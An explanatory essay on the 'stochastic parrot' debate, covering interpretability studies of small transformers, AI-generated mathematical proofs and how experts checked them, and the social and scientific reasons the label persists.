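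The taxi models did badly on this test. When the team drew the map implied by their outputs, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The models' performance also collapsed when the team forced the taxi to make detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the street map. They reached similar conclusions about models trained on Othello and on logic puzzles.

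Their tests used only the models' outputs. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the taxi models and got a different result for one of them, which had trained on random wanderings instead of efficient routes. They could identify the taxi's current intersection almost perfectly from the model's activity. When they edited the activity to place the taxi at a different corner, the model chose the right move from the new corner 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection. The model's activity also recorded the direction of the destination. Without that information, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

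Beckmann and colleagues traced the model's mistakes to losing track of its position on the map. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activity, so their representations overlap. On long rides far from the destination, which were very rare in training, the signal for the true position weakens and the signal for another intersection can exceed it. Most of these errors don't cause an illegal move because the model stores intersections with the same legal turns close together. When the researchers kept reinforcing the signal for the true position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

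The models trained on efficient routes were another matter:

| Training routes | Intersections that can be read reliably | Streets recovered | Rides completed despite forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with varying traffic | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random wanderings | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The original verdict looks right for the first two models. They could plan good routes with hardly any map, probably because a network learns little about streets that efficient routes avoid. The first model was also smaller than the other two. The third has a good map but doesn't reliably use it, since even with its position reinforced it completed only 71.9% of the rides with detours. Whichever explanation is correct, there is good reason to worry about using such a model for navigation.

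In 2025 Vafa and three colleagues asked a similar question about physics. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to give the force acting on a planet. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies is

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The formula that best described the model's answers made no physical sense, and it changed when the team used a different sample of solar systems. The model had apparently learned to extend orbits without learning the law behind them, or at least not in a form that it could apply to a new question. Kepler also described the orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, so this is a failure to find the deeper rule and not evidence of copying. As with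 the taxis, a test of outputs can't determine what was missing inside.

### How far this counts against recombination

These experiments contradict the claim that language models only ever recombine fragments of their training text. The frequencies of those fragments don't explain correct sums for unseen pairs of numbers, legal moves on impossible boards, or a publication year that changes when researchers swap one digit rule for another.

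The claim that models recombine learned rules, rather than pieces of text, may well be true of much of their arithmetic. But it is a far weaker criticism than the original claim, because a rule about last digits applies to numbers that never appeared together in training, and people who add in columns also combine memorised sums of small numbers.

The evidence that models do more than recombine their training data is strongest for small networks trained on one narrow task, where researchers can check nearly everything. For large models, the evidence comes from selected examples, which often show a shortcut or a collection of partial rules alongside a more general step. Such a model could be right about thousands of ordinary cases and wrong about an unusual one that looks no harder, and its written explanation might not show the difference. Nobody yet knows how much of a large model's everyday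 output comes from general steps and how much from association. Even the method that traced the rhymes and the sums failed to explain about three-quarters of prompts satisfactorily.

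## Results that no training text contained

Nobody can yet trace how a leading model finds a long mathematical proof, but mathematicians can often establish whether anyone had proved the result before. A model can't have copied a proof that didn't exist when its training ended. It could still have adapted the solution to a similar problem, so a new proof is stronger evidence against the retrieval claim the less it resembles problems already solved.

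### Absent, checked and not already published

A result is good evidence that a model does more than repeat its training data if the result was absent from that data, someone independent has checked it, and a literature search has found no earlier solution.

Outsiders can seldom search a model's training data, so they usually compare the data's cutoff date with the date of the first known proof. Testers also have to disconnect the model from the internet, or it might look up the answer. Another option is to use problems whose authors have never put their solutions online.

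A mathematician or a computer program can check a proof. The usual program is Lean, which accepts a proof written as code only if every step follows logically. Lean can't check whether the statement proved in the code matches the original problem, so a person has to do that.

The literature search is the least reliable check, because a solution may be in a paper that few people remember. OpenAI learned this in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, its vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" (The Decoder). The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester began listing them on a website in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones were still open (Quanta Magazine).

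Bloom called Weil's post a dramatic misrepresentation. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI acknowledged that the model had only found solutions already in the literature, and Weil deleted the post. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated" them. But GPT-5 was searching for papers, so the episode reveals little about what its parameters had stored. It does show that when few people have looked for a solution, an "open" label is weak evidence that a problem is unsolved.

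### Problems chosen in advance

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. The difference between the two sets hardly explains such a large rise.

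A high score on unpublished problems is good evidence against the copying claim but weaker evidence against the retrieval claim, because the people who wrote the problems knew how to solve them, so known methods were enough. The FrontierMath scores are also less decisive than they look because OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems and solutions, although Epoch AI held some back.

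Open problems avoid both difficulties. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. Bloom chose them as the hardest and most interesting of the 652 open problems on his site. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It could consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022 but had no internet access. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and the other four models settled none.

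This test counts every failure, whereas companies usually announce only their successes. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that when OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged unsuccessful attempts on other major problems. OpenAI did not say how many attempts had failed.

With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra settled five of the 68 conjectures, at a total cost of over $220,000. One of them dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in a set of n such numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known construction had brought the largest number down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that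 the fraction can be as small as you like for large enough sets.

Erdős had expected the opposite answer to this problem and to one of the other four. A system that simply followed the literature would have favoured his answer, but a model can avoid that bias by trying both answers and submitting whatever Lean accepts. Astra also proved one conjecture four times, apparently using three different arguments, which one would not expect from a model reproducing a stored proof. However, Adamczewski and Bloom had compared the arguments only superficially.

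First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, takes the other approach and uses problems whose solutions exist but have never been online. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research and had already solved them with short unpublished proofs. The organisers ran four AI systems, and thirty referees graded the 39 submissions without knowing who had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade. The project meets all the conditions well, but ten problems are too few for a precise success rate.

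### How a model disproved the unit distance conjecture

The most closely examined new result came on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture is about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane.

In a square grid of n points with a spacing of 1, almost 2n pairs are at distance 1, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points. A finer grid gives more pairs. In a grid with whole-number coordinates, 12 steps have length 5. Four run along the axes, such as (5, 0), and eight run diagonally, such as (3, 4). If the whole grid shrinks by a factor of five, most points have 12 partners at distance 1, which gives almost 6n pairs. Using steps of length 65 in the same way gives 36 partners. But longer steps need larger grids, so the number of partners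 grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that this limit applied to every arrangement, so that for any ε > 0 the number of pairs would stay below n¹⁺ᵋ once n was large enough.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a shorter version of the model's proof, which nine mathematicians checked and rewrote. It treats a point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. Two points are one unit apart when their difference is a number of length 1. The step (3, 4), after shrinking, becomes

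(3 + 4i) / 5 = (2 + i) / (2 − i)

This number exists because the prime 5 splits into two factors, (2 + i) and (2 − i). Other primes, such as 13, also split and supply more numbers of length 1, but each new prime requires a finer grid.

In the system of numbers a + bi, a prime can't split into more than two factors. Mathematicians also study larger number systems, in which one prime can split into many. In the rewritten proof, the prime 101 splits into f pairs of factors, and f can be as large as you like. Each pair offers k + 1 choices, so there are (k + 1)ᶠ combinations. These don't all correspond to actual numbers, because factorisation is less tidy in such systems, but they fall into a limited number of classes, h. Comparing combinations within one class gives

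count of numbers of length 1 ≥ (k + 1)ᶠ / h

The proof uses a family of systems in which h is at most r²ᶠ for a fixed r. With a large enough k, the average number of partners per point is then at least Bᶠ for some B greater than 1. The number of points n is at most Aᶠ for some fixed A, so

partners per point ≥ Bᶠ ≥ n^(log B / log A)

The exponent on the right is a fixed positive number, which Erdős thought was impossible. The points start in a space of many dimensions, and the last step projects them onto a plane while keeping the unit distances.

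The improvement is too small to see at any practical scale, so nobody would have found it by drawing points. Senger (2026) reports in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that Will Sawin, one of the nine, later got an exponent of about 0.014. With that exponent, the guaranteed number of partners grows tenfold only when the number of points grows by a factor of about 10⁷¹.

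Most of the ingredients were already known. The Golod–Shafarevich theorem of the 1960s supplies the family of number systems, and mathematicians had already used such families to construct error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. The counting step resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for a different purpose. The idea of looking for counterexamples in other number systems was not entirely new either. The step that Alon and colleagues single out as novel is letting the size of the system grow without limit to build points in a plane. Perhaps most experts believed the conjecture and so had little reason to look for a counterexample.

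The result easily meets the standard. Many papers had dealt with the problem, so someone would almost certainly have noticed an earlier solution. Nine mathematicians checked the result, and *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports two separate Lean versions, of about 15,000 and 33,000 lines. Both versions assume two older published theorems.

The proof is also hard to explain as retrieval. Specialists had access to the work on codes and sphere packing for decades without seeing how to use it here, so defenders of the retrieval claim can count that work as similar solved problems only if they define "similar" very broadly. According to Quanta Magazine, related techniques solved other important problems within days.

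### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's more famous claim is harder to assess. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that they can. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 copies of a model worked together on the proof, and that another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean.

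Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). A month later, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) showed that the Lean code does not match the paper. In one lemma, for instance, the code proves a weaker estimate than the paper states. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the study, still thinks the code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The Lean check therefore supports the claim that the equations can break down, but not every argument in the paper.

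No solution was available to copy, but people were getting close to one. OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Their work turned out to be on a different set of equations. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that other rumours questioned where the proof had come from, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Even without any leak, the rumour that a related problem had been solved would have helped OpenAI decide where to use so much computing power.

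On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, or about eleven for every published family (International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). Most results followed a fixed procedure and took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time on average, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes exceptions among the most prominent ones. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and announced revisions to 14 others (Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*).

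The collection should not be accepted or dismissed as a whole. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, and OpenAI says that some of the others could be wrong. The proofs that settle problems on Bloom's list are the most convincing, because he chose those problems before the release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the results page for the list, shows that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's collection. Experts still have most of the reading to do on the other manuscripts. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a November paper, describes mathematicians around the world as still trying to digest them.

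Two more Millennium Prize Problems followed. On 10 November, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the company's proof of one part of the Yang–Mills problem. The problem asks whether a theory that physicists use every day is mathematically sound. The committee confirmed that the Lean code addressed the right problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).

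On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Reports conflict on whether anyone independent has checked the proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported on 22 November that specialists had certified it. Three days later, the same paper's *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* said nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the proof's code correctly states the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard of the University of Oxford was 98% or 99% sure the proof was correct, but it would be premature to count it as an accepted result.

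### Disputed and rejected results

Some of OpenAI's August results were less new than the company had suggested. It had said that no one had made progress on the main result of each problem for at least a decade. According to experts cited by Scientific American, two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The solutions may still be new, but borrowing recent methods without proper credit is close to what the retrieval claim describes.

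Checking a model's training cutoff and searching published papers cannot rule out that the model got a result from its users. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. It is unclear how much, if at all, Claude's contribution depended on the group's findings.

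AI agents have done worse at research without a precise target. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and people who have worked on a question for months may judge a rival answer harshly.

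### New combinations, search and credit

The accepted proofs refute the copying claim for those answers, but people disagree about what else they show. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem can be solved by an overlooked small change to a known method. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. The retrieval claim fits those cases fairly well. Bloom makes an exception for the unit distance problem and two others, which had been the subject of many papers.

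In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), based on a July 2026 lecture, Terence Tao treats a solution's dependence on earlier literature as a matter of degree. As Adamczewski and Bloom explain his view, a model may reproduce a published solution, or it may combine known results in a way that amounts to legitimate research. "Recombination" has a much broader meaning when applied to the second kind of solution than it has in the claim about word frequencies.

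People also build on earlier work. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If they had, few people would have said that they were only repeating Balaban's papers.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a stricter test proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak. A program would receive only the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, a deep problem in number theory, and would have to settle it without outside data or theory. Success would be very hard to explain as recombination of training data. But Pierre Deligne, who proved the conjecture in 1974, relied on theory that others had spent decades building, so a program might fail only because it needed earlier work as much as he did.

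The model must have narrowed its choices enormously to find the Navier–Stokes proof, though some people give most of the credit to brute search combined with automatic checking. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the problem. If ten continuations were plausible at every step, that would be just enough to write every possible sequence of ten tokens once, and the proof fills 166 pages. Lean only checks arguments, so the model had to propose them. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defends Alpöge with Daniel Litt's image of a library holding every possible book. He says Alpöge found the volume with the proof and doesn't claim to have written it in the traditional sense, but finding the right volume in such a library is the whole difficulty.

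The amount of human help varied. In the test on 68 conjectures, nobody helped the models once they had started. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says its staff helped prepare the August manuscripts and put the proofs into Lean, while its system generated the mathematical arguments. OpenAI did not publish the prompts behind the 722 manuscripts, so outsiders can't tell whether the prompts contained useful hints.

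Choosing what to prove is also part of mathematics. Litt writes that in his own work, finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. The models must have found many such intermediate statements themselves, but people posed all the famous problems the models worked on.

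## Why the description persists

If a model produces a new proof, it can't have copied that proof, but many people who call language models parrots are making a different claim, which no proof could refute. The phrase is also now used far outside the argument about form and meaning where it began. Several explanations for why it persists are well supported, and others are guesses.

### From a paper's title to a general label

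On 2 December 2020 Gebru tweeted that Google had fired her after a dispute over the paper, which had not yet been published. Tech Brew's *Emily M. Bender Talks Large Language Models* (2021) reports that search traffic for "large language models" went from zero to 100 the following week. The scale is presumably an index where 100 marks the busiest period, so the figures show a sudden jump but not how many people were searching.

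Other works have cited the paper more than 8,000 times, according to *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview with Bender from October 2024. The American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u", joking that people are like the models, although the phrase was about how they differ. Bender says that enthusiasts first took the phrase as an insult to the models, and that people then began using it to insult each other.

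Timing probably helped the description persist. In late 2020 most language models were still components of larger systems, such as speech recognition, where they only helped choose between possible transcriptions. Bender recalls feeling "on thin ice" when she and her co-authors warned about machines that write text for people to read. When ChatGPT made that the normal use of language models two years later, the danger already had a memorable name.

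The phrase changed meaning as it spread. Bender prefers to derive it from the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, but newspapers have not always mentioned the lack of understanding. In February 2026, El País explained the phrase as the idea that models repeat their training data probabilistically. In November, by contrast, El Español described a chatbot that has learned to repeat whatever is most likely and understands none of it.

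If "parrot" mainly means "repeat", people can mistake evidence about copying for evidence about meaning. Reciting a text doesn't rule out understanding it, but a model that recites most of a *Harry Potter* book can seem to prove that models understand nothing. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat new text as evidence of understanding. Eamon Costello suggested to Bender that a system which produces new text isn't parroting. She replied that "stochastic" covers this, because the repetition is randomised and so not verbatim. Her reply fairly defends the claim about meaning, but it extends "parroting" to text that appears nowhere in the training data, which most people who hear the word won't expect.

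### Evidence and guesswork about the causes

Copying is the easiest of the four claims to demonstrate. Anyone can ask a chatbot for a famous speech and compare the answer with the original. Showing that a paragraph is new requires searching trillions of words of training text, which most companies keep secret. Copying is well documented, and people may well remember the recited speech and generalise from it, but that effect on their opinions is a guess.

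The Eliza effect, people's tendency to credit a program with understanding because it writes fluently, gives critics a better reason to discount other people's enthusiasm. It is named after ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning users' statements into questions. Julian Michael mentioned the effect when he explained to Quanta Magazine why GPT-3, which wrote text, provoked a much stronger reaction than BERT. In a 2024 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who chatted for five minutes with an unseen partner took ELIZA for a human 22% of the time and GPT-4 54% of the time. Hardly anyone thinks ELIZA understood anything, so passing for human is weak evidence of understanding. But a system that did understand would also pass, so the effect is a reason to distrust first impressions, not to conclude that a model understands nothing.

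Companies encourage the effect through design. Bender told El Español that some chatbots show moving dots while they process a request, as messaging apps do when another person is typing.

Distrust of those companies is also well documented. In Michael and colleagues' 2022 survey of language researchers, 74% thought private firms had too much influence on the field. The share was 82% among those in universities and 58% among those in industry. Some company claims have deserved distrust, such as Kevin Weil's post about the ten Erdős problems. Bender regards even warnings of an AI apocalypse as sales talk, because they present the product as all-powerful. A phrase that makes the models sound less impressive appeals to people who distrust the companies. But a company's unreliability is poor evidence about how its models work, and the survey percentages alone don't show whether the people who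 distrusted companies also doubted the models.

Old impressions of the models may also last. The encyclopedia article *Stochastic parrot*, a copy of Wikipedia's text from March 2026, still includes a trick question that Walid Saba published in 2023. In the first sentence, a favourite newspaper falls off a table and gets wet. In the second, "my favorite newspaper" fires its editor. The models were asked whether "the wet newspaper that fell down off the table" could replace "my favorite newspaper" in the second sentence. Some said yes, missing that the
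newspaper is an object in the first sentence and an institution in the second. Readers could easily assume that current models make the same mistake. It is unknown how many people's opinions date from such examples, and old impressions can't explain Bender's own view, which never depended on the models performing badly.

The best-supported explanation is that many critics are mainly discussing the ethics and effects of the models rather than how they work. The 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues was mostly about costs, training data and other risks. Gebru's podcast appearance, introduced in Duran's *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), focuses on the environmental toll of data centres and the power of technology billionaires. An essay in the Princeton journal Startwords asks whether the models are too compromised, ethically and environmentally as well as intellectually, for humanities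 scholars to accept. Bender and Alex Hanna's book stresses the remote work that thousands of people do behind the systems.

Consent is another complaint. Bender describes a presentation by the US Department of Homeland Security that treated the companies' trained parameters as the intellectual property needing protection, rather than the work of the people whose text they had collected. Salvaggio takes "stochastic parrot" to mean roughly a system that writes fluently without informed intention or accountability. Even if a model proves a famous conjecture, it has still used electricity and learned from the work of people who were never asked. But "parrot" is a poor name for these complaints, because it invites people to respond by pointing to such a proof, which doesn't address them.

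### Camps in language research

Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India told Quanta Magazine that she agreed with some of Bender's points but disliked how the whole field had split for and against the paper. The quarrel upset her enough that she left Twitter. Julie Kallini, then an undergraduate at Princeton, noticed that professors she looked up to were on different sides, and she didn't know which to join. Liam Dugan said that doctoral students who wanted to do lasting research more or less had to choose a side, because the choice determined how they looked at problems. By 2025 the two sides were familiar enough for the Computer History Museum to bill a debate as "Parrots vs. Sparks".

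Sam Bowman told Quanta Magazine that one reason for the split was that the company researchers who did much of the early work on scaling had never been close to academic language research, so the two groups came to hold different ideas of what was happening. Financial stakes added to the suspicion, as Tal Linzen's complaint about them shows.

Negative results also met with hostility. After Yejin Choi published her multiplication results, people who do no empirical research asked whether she had done her experiments correctly. She said that had never happened before. This is only one person's account, but such reactions may make critics less willing to believe the other side's good results.

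The 2022 survey provides firmer evidence that researchers misjudged one another, though its method may explain part of the gap between guessed support for scaling (47%) and actual support (17%). Respondents chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the survey team counted each choice as the middle of its range. A respondent who had no idea and picked the middle range therefore counted as guessing 50%.

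Ignorance doesn't explain another result as easily. Half of the respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, but the average guess of that share was at least 12 percentage points too low. A respondent who picked the middle range out of ignorance would have been right. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses made slightly larger errors than those who were only slightly confident.

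Sceptics of scaling who felt outnumbered might have found a short slogan more attractive, though the survey didn't ask about slogans.

### Could any evidence refute it?

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro, a neurobiologist who studies insects, accuses some sceptics of holding a position that no evidence could change. He compares them with scientists who explained away each new sign of intelligence in crows, first as instinct and then as conditioned reflex. He accepts that "stochastic parrot" was a reasonable description of BERT and GPT-2, but objects to its continued use. He asks sceptics to imagine that models keep improving as they have over the past five years, and to say at what point they would concede that this is no longer mimicry. He wants them to name a test that someone could run, apply the same standard to people and animals, and commit to it before the results come in.

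He also puts the charge mathematically. Suppose a critic says that real intelligence requires some further property, E. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule says that

odds of E after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | E) / P(evidence | no E)

If the critic also says that a model without E could behave exactly like a model with it, and look the same inside, the two probabilities are equal and the fraction is 1. A critic who starts with odds of 1 to 99 will still have those odds after any number of proofs. Gilestro concludes that E explains nothing and should be dropped, by Ockham's razor. But by the same equation, evidence can't support the belief that the models do have E either.

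Gilestro exempts some sceptics from his criticism. He thinks sceptics are doing ordinary science when they say that a model's symbols need a causal link to perception and action, and specify what would show such a link. He also thinks it is legitimate to check whether test questions were in the training data, but not to dismiss every success as contamination, since mathematicians learn from solved problems too.

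*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates seven claims that people make with the phrase and gives a verdict on each.

| Name | Claim about language models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They are Markov chains over tokens | Dead |
| Optimisation-artefact | Their competence is brittle and collapses in unfamiliar cases | Ill or dead |
| Unreasoning | They lack the right kind of internal process | Ill or dead |
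| Frozen | They can't really update their beliefs | Dead |
| Teleological | They have no real goals | Ill |
| Social-normative | Nobody can hold them to account, so they can't take part in giving reasons | Can't be refuted |
| Spiritual | They lack some non-computational ingredient | Can't be refuted |

Some of these verdicts are too hasty. A model that picks each token using a limited window of earlier text is technically a Markov chain, with every possible window as one of its states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, the number of states has about 4,700 digits. But the model does not get its probabilities by counting what followed each state in the training text. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether language models are Markov chains.

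The post uses the researcher Andrew Critch's term "conflationary alliance" for a group held together by an ambiguous word. People who mean any of the seven claims can agree that models are stochastic parrots, and a critic who loses the argument over one claim can switch to another without saying so. The post allows that this may be unintentional. Even the phrase's creators now disagree. According to the post, a 2025 paper by Margaret Mitchell and others opposes autonomous AI agents on safety grounds and accepts that models do far more than parrot, while Bender and Hanna's book calls them "souped-up autocomplete".

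Bender answers that the phrase is a description, not a hypothesis. She told Costello and colleagues that it means a model has no inner life. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, add that even flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent. This is a coherent position about what words should mean, and Gilestro's demand for a test doesn't refute it. But anyone who uses the phrase to predict that models will fail at new problems has turned it into a hypothesis, which should be judged by results. Gary Marcus accepts the risk that events will prove him badly wrong. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, he once put the chance that current approaches would fail to scale to AGI at about 90%.

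### The same test for enthusiasts

Enthusiasts can protect their view from evidence too, by counting every fluent success as understanding. Mitchell (2026) says in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* that the phrase "stochastic parrot" was meant to name this error, in which people conclude that a model is intelligent because they associate fluent language with intelligence. Bender and Inie trace a similar worry to the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976 he warned that a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question, and suggested calling it "G0034" to see whether anyone still believed that it understood. The term "reasoning model" carries the same risk, since the name alone doesn't show that the model's written working is reasoning.

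Impressive scores need the same care. One of Gilestro's first examples of evidence that sceptics brush aside is GPT-4's 90th-percentile score on the American bar exam. Eric Martínez showed in 2024 that this figure came from comparing GPT-4 with a group that included many people who had already failed the exam. He estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates, which is still good but much less striking.

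Gilestro also objects to a 2025 study that described models' success at rating news sources as an illusion of knowledge. The six models agreed with expert ratings 85–97% of the time, while ordinary people did no better than chance. Gilestro sees a double standard, and he may be right. But a model could also match the experts by using memorised text about each outlet, so the agreement alone doesn't show good judgement.

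Excusing the models' failures is also part of the problem. Early chatbots often said that "strawberry" contains two r's, which Gilestro attributes partly to models reading chunks of text instead of letters. That explanation is reasonable, but if every failure is explained away, no failure can count against the models. An enthusiast could meet Gilestro's own conditions by naming in advance a task that a system with real understanding should not fail, and accepting the result if the model fails it.
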